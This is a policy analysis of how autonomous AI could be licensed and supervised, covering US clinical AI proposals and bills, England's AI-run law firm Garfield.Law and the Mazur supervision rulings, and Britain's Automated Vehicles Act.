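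Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, adapted these arrangements into three levels of supervision for AI and proposed that the FDA choose the level for each product. Their example is a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a supervisory protocol, a physician would have to approve every diagnosis and prescription in advance. Under a collaborative protocol, the physician might check every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. That physician would have to work at the clinic, practise in the relevant specialty and be trained to oversee the product. An independent product would need no physician oversight, but the FDA would reserve this level for products with the lowest risks. Products for critical conditions could always require a supervisory protocol.

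They want a doctor involved partly because the alternatives are poor. They cite an estimate by the FDA that it receives reports of only 0.5% of medical device incidents, and patients often can't tell whether a diagnosis was sound.

The analogy works well for the written protocol. A clinic could let the software treat ordinary high blood pressure by itself but require a physician when the patient has recently had a heart attack. The rule works as long as the software knows about the heart attack.

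The evidence on nurse practitioners applies less well to AI. Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review which concluded that independent practice improved access to care, particularly in rural areas, without lowering its quality, and they predict similar benefits from independent AI. But the nurses in those studies had already trained and qualified. Morrell and colleagues left training and licensing requirements out of their comparison of state rules, so they adopted the light supervision without the preparation that makes it reasonable. Bressman's and Bergman's proposals try to fill this gap with examinations and supervised practice.

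Another difference is that software can treat many patients at once, while a nurse treats one at a time. Morrell and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it also gives the doctor more to check. If a nurse writes 20 prescriptions a day and a doctor checks every tenth one, the doctor checks two. If software writes 2,000 a day, the doctor has 200 to check, which would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. The doctor would have to check a smaller share or spend less time on each.

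The penalties also differ. A Florida nurse who practises beyond her licence can lose it. Under the AI proposal, the regulator would revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the physician's authority to supervise such products, so the penalty would fall mainly on the physician.

### Examinations and a hospital residency

Bressman and colleagues propose that a clinical AI first pass tests in defined skills. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, compares these to a doctor's national board examinations. The AI would then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot at accredited health systems. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, such as interpreting images, the patients it may serve and how much it may do alone. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, as it already decides which procedures a surgeon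 may perform, and could switch the system off if the results fell short.

The system would retake updated tests every year, and the licensing board would review reports of its performance with patients. Ideally the board would be a new federal body that could put a system on probation, order a fix, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Existing bodies could share the work instead, with the FDA testing systems before release and state medical boards handling discipline.

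The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm the system caused while working under a restricted licence or performing a high-risk function. The developer would become liable, including for malpractice, when the system worked with more autonomy. Dattani expects this clarity about liability to help insurers offer cover.

Making developers responsible when AI acts without a clinician is sensible, since a clinician who never sees a case cannot prevent the mistake. But Bressman and colleagues would grant more autonomy mainly for lower-risk functions, which would leave clinicians and hospitals responsible for the most harmful errors. A hospital could demand in its contract that the developer share the cost of these errors, though a small clinic might lack the bargaining power. Under spot checks like the ones Utah plans, it also isn't obvious whether the physician supervises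 the unchecked cases or the developer has taken responsibility for them.

### A licence for one clinic

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel focus on AI agents that make decisions about care independently, with no clinician reviewing each case. Hodges (2026) reproduces their definition in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. They base their argument on the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI can stretch the existing workforce only so far, and that letting software handle a defined part of the work almost unsupervised is "the only path that actually expands capacity".

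His example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI system for the centre would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty examinations. This is stricter than the rule for people, who need only pass. The system would then work in the clinic, with human clinicians supervising it and reviewing its cases, until it had performed adequately with a set number of patients. After that, it would get a licence for that setting, which it would have to renew every year or two. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

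A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department would run the scheme, and fees from developers would fund it. Hospitals and clinics would have to validate each system on their own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), as a warning that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in another hospital's patients.

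The plan would be difficult to carry out in the example's clinic, which has no physicians to review the supervised cases or, later, to sign the prescriptions. Doctors elsewhere could review cases remotely, but they are also in short supply. Bressman's accredited centres would have the necessary experts, but their patients might differ greatly from those of a rural clinic, and Bergman wants to avoid that mismatch. A sensible compromise might be to start in a well-staffed hospital and then run a shorter trial in each new setting.

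### The Cicero Institute's bill

The Cicero Institute's bill licenses a company to provide a clinical service, so the licence is an operator licence, even though the bill refers to a new type of "provider". Each licence has a class and an autonomy level. Class A covers services that do not rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers software the FDA has cleared, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. Level L0 is for exempt tools whose owners want a licence anyway, L1 is for advice on critical or urgent conditions, L2 is for action under human supervision, and L3 is for action without it. Even an L2 system may order tests and prescribe any drug that is not a controlled substance.

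Suppose a company wants its software to adjust blood-pressure medicine with no clinician reviewing individual cases. If the software lacks FDA clearance, the company needs a Class A licence at level L3. The director of the state's licensing division has 30 days to say what is missing from the application, and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the plan needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence. Its representative only has to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the company meets the insurance, bonding, safety and reporting requirements. The provisional licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides.

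The Institute worries that an agency can block an application by ignoring it, which does happen with permits. But this remedy could let the company treat patients before any official has read its safety data. The threat of perjury deters a company from lying about its product, but does little to stop a company that sincerely overrates it. A deadline that triggered a refund or a right to go to court would put pressure on the agency without exposing patients to an unreviewed product.

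A new licence is ordinarily provisional for two years. During that time, the director may limit the number of patients, the region or the conditions, and may require physicians to review a certain number of cases. To gain full status, the system must perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. A company can ask to end the provisional period early if it has clearly met the benchmarks.

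The bill then weakens some of these limits through a "right to try". The limits on patient numbers and location do not apply to patients who consent and have a doctor's referral if, for example, they are terminally ill, have several chronic conditions or cannot see a suitable clinician in time. Many of these patients have the most to gain, but a cautious trial would add them last because their cases are complicated and they have less margin for error.

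Every licensed company would need malpractice insurance (the bill's example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total) and a bond of at least $50,000. Patients could sue the company as a health-care provider. During the provisional period, however, the bill would cap damages for non-financial harm, such as pain, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. The example insurance would pay for only three claims at the $1 million limit, which is little coverage for a flaw that could affect thousands of patients, although the bill would require companies to take the number of patients into account.

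The bill also imposes the duty of loyalty that Desai and Riedl wanted developers to build into AI agents. The software must act solely in the patient's best clinical interest, and the company may not show advertisements during care. But when the software recommends an affiliated pharmacy or specialist, the company can satisfy the duty by clearly disclosing the affiliation, even if a human doctor might reasonably have recommended a different one. Patients who already trust the software may not treat that disclosure as a warning.

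| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | Ideally a new federal board | A new federal office | The director of a state licensing division |
| Entry test | Tests in defined skills | Median score or better on doctors' examinations | An application, possibly with benchmarks |
| Supervised start | At accredited centres | In the clinic that will use the system | If the director requires it |
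| Renewal or checks | Yearly retesting | Renewal every one or two years | Yearly performance reports |
| Who answers for harm | Clinician and hospital, then developer as autonomy grows | Much of the responsibility falls on the clinic or hospital | The licensed company, with a temporary cap on some damages |

### Whether examinations predict performance with patients

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, objects to reusing exams written for people. In the article that Awesome Capital reposted, he argues that software needs its own tests because it can give humanlike answers while working nothing like a person. He uses the term "fragile frontier" to describe how a model can excel at one test and fail badly at another.

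Passing a medical examination seems to be weaker evidence of competence for a program than for a doctor. An examination samples a small part of a doctor's ability, and examiners trust the sample because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can usually also tell when a patient has misunderstood what they said. Examiners can't assume that a program's abilities go together in the same way. Examination questions also tend to supply the relevant facts, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a drug or a symptom.

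Bergman can reply that examinations are only the entry requirement and that the supervised period tests the system on real patients. But he has not given the numbers needed to judge how much that period would prove. If a system completed 300 supervised cases without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 1 in 100. At that rate, a clinic with 10,000 visits a year would expect 100 serious errors. Supervision can reveal a bad system fairly quickly, but showing that serious errors are rare takes many more cases.

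### Who holds the licence

In an editorial accompanying Bressman's article, Eve Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye called the proposal "a clever thought experiment", according to the summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They named two obstacles: defining who is responsible and making sure that regulators have enough expertise.

The editorial identified a real weakness in how Bressman's scheme assigns responsibility. *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) reports that the developer would get a licence for the base model. Yet Bressman and his co-authors criticise device rules because several companies may have shaped the finished product. If a hospital buys a licensed model that another firm has adapted and connected to a drug database, the board has not tested the system used in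 patients' care. Bergman makes a similar point about White House plans for voluntary review of the most powerful models before release. Such a review would cover the model, he says, but "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

Licensing the company that runs the service, as the Cicero bill does, establishes who is accountable, but it doesn't give that company control over a model it rents from someone else. The bill requires companies to keep a record of every version of their system for two years, but exempts outside components they can't access, including general-purpose language models. For many products, the exemption would cover the component that does most of the reasoning.

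### Whether medical boards should decide

Medical boards know how to judge doctors, but probably few can judge software. Morrell and colleagues were unsure whether state boards would want the job or be able to do it. Even specialists lack settled methods. Majid Afshar, a critical-care and digital-health physician at the University of Wisconsin, told Medscape that "we're still figuring out the governance and metrics to use." Bergman therefore wants one federal body to certify competence, leaving states to handle matters such as supervision and enforcement. That would save 50 states from each hiring the same scarce experts, but a mistake by the federal body would affect the whole country.

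The other complaint about boards is that doctors may use them to protect their own incomes. The January draft of the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) already included a finding that regulation must not serve the economic interests of human incumbents. The history of nurse practitioners gives the suspicion some support. The American Medical Association has campaigned against letting them practise independently, but the review that Morrell and colleagues cite found no loss of quality where states allowed it. This doesn't prove that doctors were thinking of their incomes, because people can sincerely overrate their own training.

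Opposition to clinical AI also comes from outside the profession. In Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), 11 organisations from various sectors asked the Federation to press state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until somebody has reviewed their legality and safety. Regulators would do better to examine the objection than the motive behind it, because an objection to an unsafe system is just as valid when it comes from a competitor.

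The Cicero bill addresses this with a nine-member advisory board made up of four clinicians, one public representative and four experts in fields such as health technology, AI or ethics. Two-thirds of the board, or six members, must approve any general rule that materially narrows what licensed systems may do or makes it materially harder to enter the market. Such a rule must also be supported by substantial evidence of a risk to patients and be the least restrictive way of dealing with that risk. The director can loosen a rule or suspend a single company without such a vote.

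This stops the clinicians from imposing restrictions by themselves. But the bill replaces the risk that doctors will capture the regulator with the risk that AI companies will. Any four members can block a new safety rule, and the four technology and ethics seats could all go to people friendly to the industry. A demanding pass mark might count as a barrier to entry and need six votes. The governor appoints every member and can dismiss any of them without a reason.

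Existing boards would lose nearly all their influence, though a board such as Utah's could still write a letter of protest. The bill makes the director responsible for verifying safety data and forbids other boards to restrict the lawful use of a licensed service. The Cicero Institute, however, says on its website that the provisional period lets "the Medical Board" verify the data.

### Congress and the states

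Both academic proposals require new federal powers, and Congress has so far created neither Bressman's board nor Bergman's office. The Cicero bill has no force until a state enacts it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted the bill's text as a draft policy titled *Clinical AI Services Act*. Its members have to approve the draft before it becomes official. A bill in the Iowa Legislature would set up a similar "board of autonomous medical practice".

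David Schweikert, a Republican representative from Arizona, introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on 7 January 2025. It would let an AI system count as a "practitioner" who can prescribe drugs under federal law if state law authorises the system to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill does not specify which drugs it covers, in what settings, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions, according to *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025), from the Office of Rep. David Schweikert. Physicians told Medscape that it "seems premature". In late August 2026 the bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, its location since introduction, according to the bill-tracking site Modern Action.

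The Healthy Technology Act would therefore remove a federal obstacle without itself granting a licence, leaving the conditions to the FDA and the states. Utah's promise not to enforce its rules might not count as authorisation under state law, but adopting the Cicero bill probably would. The federal bill also calls the technology itself the practitioner but doesn't say who is accountable for it, so a state would have to decide that too.

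Other states have moved in the opposite direction, especially on therapy. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). They include Colorado, whose law took effect in August, and Maine, where offering AI therapy without a licensed professional has been an unfair trade practice since July. *Health AI Policy Tracker* (Manatt Health, 2026) found that many 2026 bills repeat the text of earlier laws, including Illinois's.

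Nevada's law bars AI from providing any service that would count as professional mental or behavioural health care "if provided by a natural person", as the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care* (2025) explains. The Cicero bill uses almost the same test to identify clinical AI, but it allows AI to be licensed for services that would be medical practice if a human performed them, and may require a licence.

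Some states protect professional titles without restricting the work AI can do, as Oregon does for nurses. Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules* describes California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, which forbids AI developers to use words or design features that imply a health-care licence and lets professional licensing boards seek court orders against offenders. A chatbot can comply with this law without changing its advice. A later California bill would also bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgement, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

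Other laws reserve only one kind of decision for humans. Holland & Knight (2026) report that from January 2027, health insurers in Georgia may use AI to help process coverage requests, but a licensed health-care provider must review and approve any refusal. This protects patients from wrongful refusals, the more harmful error, while letting software speed up approvals.

It is unclear whether these state laws would stand under Bergman's plan, which would make federal certification binding on the states but let them keep their rules on scope of practice. Nevada might then be able to exclude an AI therapist that the federal office had certified as competent.

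## A law firm in England whose work is done by AI

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, licensed a company called Garfield.Law on 14 March 2025, according to the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. Garfield's AI software helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the courts. The company holds an ordinary law firm's licence, of a type that has existed for more than a decade, whereas Utah only promised not to enforce its rules against Doctronic.

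### The work reserved for lawyers

The Legal Services Act 2007 sets aside six "reserved legal activities" for authorised people and firms: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain legal documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. The Court of Appeal explained in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026) that conducting litigation includes starting a claim and taking formal steps in it. Conducting litigation without being entitled to is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, unless the person did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were not entitled.

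People may conduct their own lawsuits, but they may not hand that right to an unauthorised outsider, even through a power of attorney. Such an outsider may do purely mechanical jobs, such as delivering the letter that contains the claim form, but may not take on responsibility for the lawsuit. So a customer's click on "approve" probably would not entitle an unlicensed AI company to run the customer's case.

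Much of the work around a lawsuit is not reserved. An official summary of the Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) lists seven tasks that are unlikely to count as conducting litigation, including work before a claim starts, legal advice, letters to the other side and gathering evidence. The court cautioned that the parties had largely agreed on this list instead of arguing it. If the list is right, a software company could send demand letters without a licence, and Garfield needs one mainly for formal steps such as issuing the claim.

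### From an unpaid invoice to a hearing

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because suing cost too much. The founders spent two years building and testing the system, and the SRA spent eight months reviewing the product, the people and the risks, as Young recounted in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

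A business starts by uploading the unpaid invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the time limit for suing has passed, advises whether there is a claim, and looks at company records to see if the debtor is solvent. It then offers a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The client reviews the facts in the letter before it goes out, and the letter tells the debtor that Garfield is an AI service.

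If the debtor replies, the software assesses the reasons for not paying, asks the client for anything it needs and drafts a response. It can then issue a claim in the small claims court. If the debtor ignores the claim, the software can ask for default judgment. If the debtor defends the claim, the software answers the defence and prepares the bundle of documents for trial and a written outline of the argument. Young told the Law Gazette that the software could do everything except argue the case aloud.

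The system combines a large language model with an expert system, a set of rules that specialists wrote to follow the courts' procedural rules. Young said that the client provides the facts and the system provides the procedure and the recommendations. This division makes the product easy to use, but it also determines which mistakes a client can catch.

### Which safeguards are in the licence

In its announcement, the SRA described five main safeguards. The software cannot propose case law, because language models tend to invent it. It takes each step only after the client has approved that step. Claims get closer oversight during the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for all the software's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

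The Law Gazette described the limits on case law and autonomy as "conditions" set by the SRA, but neither these limits nor the extra oversight at launch appear on the public register. The register lists only the general conditions for licensed bodies, any obligations under the SRA's licensing rules or legislation, and a permission for some financial work connected with legal services. The requirements for solicitors' accountability and insurance are binding, but they come from general rules for law firms and would apply even if Garfield used no AI.

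The register's wording allows for further obligations, so the SRA may have made the AI safeguards binding in some other way. But a customer can't tell from the register whether Garfield would break its licence if it stopped requiring client approval. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also has gaps, but anyone can read what Doctronic promised.

The register also doesn't limit Garfield to small debts. It permits five of the six reserved activities, including probate and appearing in court, and excludes only notarial work. The £10,000 ceiling therefore seems to be a product choice, not a limit in the licence. Young has mentioned housing disrepair claims as a possible next step, and nothing on the register suggests that he would need a new licence for them.

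The ban on case law is a sensible limit that a developer can test, but language models also invent other things. Legal Cheek's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* (2026) describes how the law firm Pinsent Masons cited a non-existent insolvency rule after a junior lawyer relied on AI research. A ban on case law would not have prevented this error. Garfield's written-out procedural rules may help, though the public evidence doesn't show how often they catch an invented rule.

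Young holds both of the firm's accountable roles, head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. One person can do both jobs in a small firm, and combining them leaves no doubt about whom to blame. But it also means that Young, who as co-founder has the most to gain from the firm's growth, must decide whether the firm is complying with the rules.

On 31 July 2026 the Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA, approved the SRA's proposals to separate the two equivalent compliance roles in law firms, according to Mondaq's *Lawyers Covered* (2026). The SRA proposed this to protect clients' money after the law firm Axiom Ince failed. Sole practitioners objected to the cost. It is unclear whether the change will require Garfield to appoint a second person.

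### When a solicitor delegates to a person

Six months after Garfield got its licence, a dispute over a legal bill cast doubt on ordinary delegation in law firms. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed more than £50,000 in fees from two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. It hired a second firm, where Peter Middleton filed the claim online and signed its particulars as "Head of Commercial Litigation". Middleton had no practising certificate, but a solicitor, Robert Ashall, supervised him, speaking to him regularly about cases and meeting him monthly to discuss his work.

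Mazur and Stuart argued that Middleton was conducting litigation unlawfully. In September 2025 the High Court accepted their view of the law in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*. Mr Justice Sheldon ruled that an unauthorised employee may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation but may not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. He also ruled that the firm's authorisation does not cover such an employee. He did not decide whether Middleton had conducted the litigation or only supported it.

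Large parts of the profession had been working in the way the judge called unlawful. Law centres, which give free legal help, have up to five unauthorised caseworkers for each solicitor. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), most of whose members are not personally authorised to conduct litigation, took the case to the Court of Appeal.

On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Sir Colin Birss, who wrote the judgment, distinguished two phrases in the Act. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, and to "carry on" that conduct means to direct, control and be responsible for them. A clerk who files a claim for a solicitor commits no offence, because the solicitor is the one carrying on the litigation.

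Much of the argument was about whether a solicitor must approve every claim before it goes to court. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that this was required even if the deadline was about to expire and nobody could reach the solicitor. The SRA proposed an exception for simple debt claims, where staff could follow detailed flow charts that showed when to ask for help. It accepted that some claims would then start without the solicitor knowing. The Law Society adopted the exception, and the court went further, holding that the Act does not generally require prior approval.

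The supervising solicitor must put in place proper arrangements for management, supervision and control. The court left the details to the regulators. Some tasks need approval in advance, but for routine ones, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the work may be enough. The solicitor also still has professional duties, including to maintain proper standards, act in the client's best interests and be honest with the court.

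A solicitor can't meet these requirements by being responsible in name only. CILEX accepted that a solicitor who went away for a year would not be taking responsibility for the cases, although a week's holiday would be fine. New Law Journal's *Mazur ruling puts firms on supervision alert* (2026) gives the test as whether the employee is "in truth" acting for the authorised person. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) advises firms to keep full records of how they supervise, because a mistake could be a crime.

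### Whether the ruling reaches software

None of the three issues in the appeal concerned software, so everything in this part is inference. The law firm CMS had already raised a possible connection after the High Court's ruling, warning that unauthorised staff, "or software acting as their proxy", might end up making decisions that only a solicitor may make.

The appeal probably helps Garfield. If carrying on litigation means directing it and being responsible for it, a solicitor can do that without personally filing each claim. Part of Garfield's system also matches the SRA's example of a simple debt claim that follows a flow chart. And the court accepted sampling in routine cases, which fits Young's plans. At launch he was checking every output himself, but he expected to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results.

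But sampling a program's work is different from sampling a clerk's. The clerks in the judgment were often highly experienced, and under the SRA's guidance for charities and other non-profit bodies, the freedom a solicitor may give staff depends on their competence. An experienced clerk can stop and ask about a strange case, but software needs a trigger to detect it. As with Doctronic, an update can also make last month's sample a poor guide to this month's work. A careful solicitor would want to test each new version and check unusual cases more often than ordinary ones.

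The appeal didn't need to address whether a licensed firm can conduct litigation through software with no individual solicitor in control. The High Court was concerned that a firm's authorisation does not extend to the employee who does the work. A firm might argue that software is not a person, so nobody besides the firm needs to be authorised. In practice, the SRA has prevented Garfield from relying on this argument by holding named solicitors responsible, and a court that cared about "direction and control" might well reject it anyway.

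According to Legal Futures, Birss, a senior judge, had earlier called the kind of technology Garfield demonstrated "absolutely at the core" of what could be done for access to justice. His praise suggests some sympathy for the model, but it has no legal force.

### What clients can judge for themselves

Client approval and professional supervision serve different purposes. When clients approve a letter, they confirm that they want to send it and that its facts are right. They know whether they did the work, what they charged and what the customer said, so they are more likely than a solicitor who never met the customer to spot a wrong amount or a missing payment, and are often the only people who could.

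Clients are much less able to judge the law than the facts. In England, the usual time limit for suing over a contract is six years. Suppose a plumber has an unpaid invoice that is almost that old, and the software miscalculates the deadline and recommends sending another reminder. The plumber would approve the letter because every fact in it is true, and he could then lose the right to sue. A solicitor who checked the file would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, though trained reviewers also miss machines' errors.

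Approval also gives the client little protection when the danger lies in something the software left out. A client can read a draft defence to a counterclaim and agree with all of it without realising that the best argument is missing. Asking the client to approve more steps doesn't help, and may make things worse if the client starts approving them without reading.

The client's approval also doesn't protect the person being sued. A client may be happy with a claim that overstates the debt, whereas a solicitor has a duty to the court. In 1940 the House of Lords ordered a solicitor to pay costs because of how his clerk had conducted a case, even though the solicitor had left the litigation to the clerk. Young argues that defendants benefit from Garfield because they receive properly presented claims instead of muddled ones from people without lawyers. That is plausible, but it depends on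 someone other than the client checking that the claims are sound.

The law draws much the same distinction. A client's consent cannot authorise an outsider to conduct litigation, but a solicitor's supervision can make it lawful for an unauthorised employee to do litigation tasks. Client approval is therefore best seen as an addition to supervision, and it would be a mistake to let Garfield's solicitors check less because clients are approving more.

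Garfield also sells its system to other law firms, whose solicitors can check the legal reasoning as well as the facts. Legal Futures reported that some of these firms expected their clients to prefer a service with human oversight. A sole trader who uses Garfield directly pays less, but relies on Garfield's own staff to check the legal reasoning.

### The firm's record so far

Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human-resources consultant, had used it to pursue unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which hired solicitors and brought a counterclaim. After a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, the judge awarded her £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim, as Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reports. She paid Garfield about £400 in fees.

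Young called it the first trial an "AI lawyer" had won against human opposition. This overstates the AI's role, because a human barrister, Dominic Li, presented her case. Li said the AI-drafted documents were "more than sufficient for the purposes of this ...", according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). The result is decent evidence that the software can prepare a contested small claim, but weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes, since a good claim can succeed despite imperfect paperwork.

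The same article reports that no lawyer handled the work before the trial. This could mean that no solicitor drafted the documents, which is the service the SRA approved. But if no solicitor supervised the work, that would be hard to reconcile with the SRA's announcement and, on the reasoning in *Mazur*, could also be a legal problem.

By June 2026 the firm said it had processed more than 600 claims, worth between £30 and £10,000 each, and recovered around £500,000. That is about £800 per claim, which would rarely justify hiring a solicitor, so the service probably helps people who would otherwise have given up. But these are the firm's own figures, and they don't show how many claims failed or how often a solicitor had to correct a draft.

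The volume is also modest, at 600 claims in a little over a year, or around 11 a week. Legal Futures put the team at about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister, though the Law Gazette described a start-up with five employees. It is unclear whether Young has moved to sampling, but at this volume Garfield's solicitors could plausibly still read every important document.

### A second firm and new guidance

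The SRA has since authorised a second firm that works only through technology. LawFairy (2026) announced its authorisation in February, and it began with immigration law. It reaches its answers by following legal rules that people have encoded as fixed decision paths, without generative AI, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), in the International Bar Association's magazine, less precisely describes the firm as delivering its services entirely through AI.

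Fixed rules make supervision easier in one respect. They always give the same answer for the same facts, so a solicitor can inspect the rules themselves and not just a sample of results. The solicitor would still have to make sure the rules are up to date and that users have understood the questions.

In May 2026 the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued more general guidance that treats the use of AI as outsourcing, according to Mondaq's *The BSB Have Released AI Guidance. Should The SRA Follow Suit?*. Barristers stay responsible for the work, as they would if they sent it to an outside contractor. That comparison suits a barrister who buys a tool from a software company, but Garfield runs its own system and can change it, so the supervised clerk in *Mazur* is a closer comparison.

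On 17 August the SRA issued a warning notice on the misuse of AI, after receiving 42 reports of possible misuse in a year. In the notice, according to Mondaq's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Issues A Warning Notice On The Misuse Of AI*, the SRA stresses that AI has no separate legal personality and that the people who use it remain responsible. Solicitors must check that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, protect confidential information and supervise their junior and unauthorised colleagues.

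How well these duties work depends partly on whether the SRA looks for problems before clients complain. In 2025 it promised to monitor Garfield closely. In its business plan for 2026/27, the SRA says it will set up a team to contact firms and deal with risks early. Its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, described the present organisation as "a largely reactive regulator". Relying on complaints is a particular weakness with a service like Garfield's, because clients can't report legal errors they don't notice.

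## Driverless vehicles

A driving licence is probably the most familiar permission to do something dangerous. The state tests each driver and can later fine them for running a red light, or ban them after enough offences. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to test, fine or ban. Great Britain, Germany and California have each moved most of the driver's duties to companies, though Germany also requires a human who can reach the car by radio.

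### Great Britain puts a company behind each vehicle

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State (in practice, the transport secretary) may authorise a vehicle that satisfies the "self-driving test". The vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls its motion and no one is watching the vehicle or the road in order to intervene immediately. Driver-assistance systems that steer and brake but depend on an attentive human therefore do not qualify.

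A vehicle passes the test only for particular places and circumstances, which the authorisation must list. For example, a car could pass on motorways but fail on country lanes.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it travels with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when judging safety, and may not authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the statement. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

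That benchmark is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure it. A car might crash less often per mile than careful drivers do and still, in some rare situation, do something no careful driver would. The statement of principles will have to address both crash rates and these rare failures.

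Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, normally a company such as the manufacturer or the software developer. The entity has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. It must also be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job. The financial requirement helps with the judgment-proof problem, though the Act leaves the amount to regulations.

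The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* then divides self-driving features into those that need a "user-in-charge" and those that do not. A user-in-charge is a person who sits where they could take control of the vehicle but is not controlling it. While the feature is engaged, section 47 protects that person from prosecution for the way the vehicle is driven, with some exceptions. For example, if the car speeds while they are reading a book, they do not commit a speeding offence.

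The car may still issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for a request that the user-in-charge take over. The minister must set requirements so that people with disabilities can perceive the demand and everyone has enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and must also cope if the person never responds. These requirements matter because someone who has been reading for an hour is poorly prepared to drive in an emergency.

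The immunity depends on the company's authorisation. If the minister suspends the authorisation, the person in the seat no longer counts as a user-in-charge and could be prosecuted like any other driver. The Act therefore requires measures to reduce the chance that people unknowingly use a vehicle whose authorisation has changed.

Other self-driving features work without a user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi. Nobody aboard can be expected to deal with a flat tyre or a police officer at the window, so the Act lets the minister create a licence for operators of these journeys. A licensed operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, and would have to meet similar standards of repute, financial standing and competence. The self-driving entity would still be broadly responsible for how the car drives, though one company could fill both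 roles.

The Act makes individuals as well as companies criminally liable for safety information, since a company cannot go to prison. A company commits a crime if it gives the minister false or misleading information about safety, or fails to provide information it was required to give. The minister can require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for that information. If the company commits the offence, the nominee is also guilty unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty too if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

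Under the Act, individuals can go to prison for hiding a danger, but not for the software's mistake itself. This seems right, because an executive may have been unable to prevent a particular error in such a complex system, but can always decide whether to report a known one.

### What Britain allows before the full scheme starts

Most of this is not yet in force. The official text marks the authorisation and operator-licensing provisions as prospective, and in 2025 the government aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Brian Wong of the law firm Burges Salmon explains the interim route for pilot schemes in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance*.

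The part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* on passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. It lets companies apply for permits, lasting up to five years, to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles. Under section 85, services that resemble taxis or private hire vehicles need consent before they can get a permit. During the pilot period, any safety driver must hold a taxi or private hire licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*.

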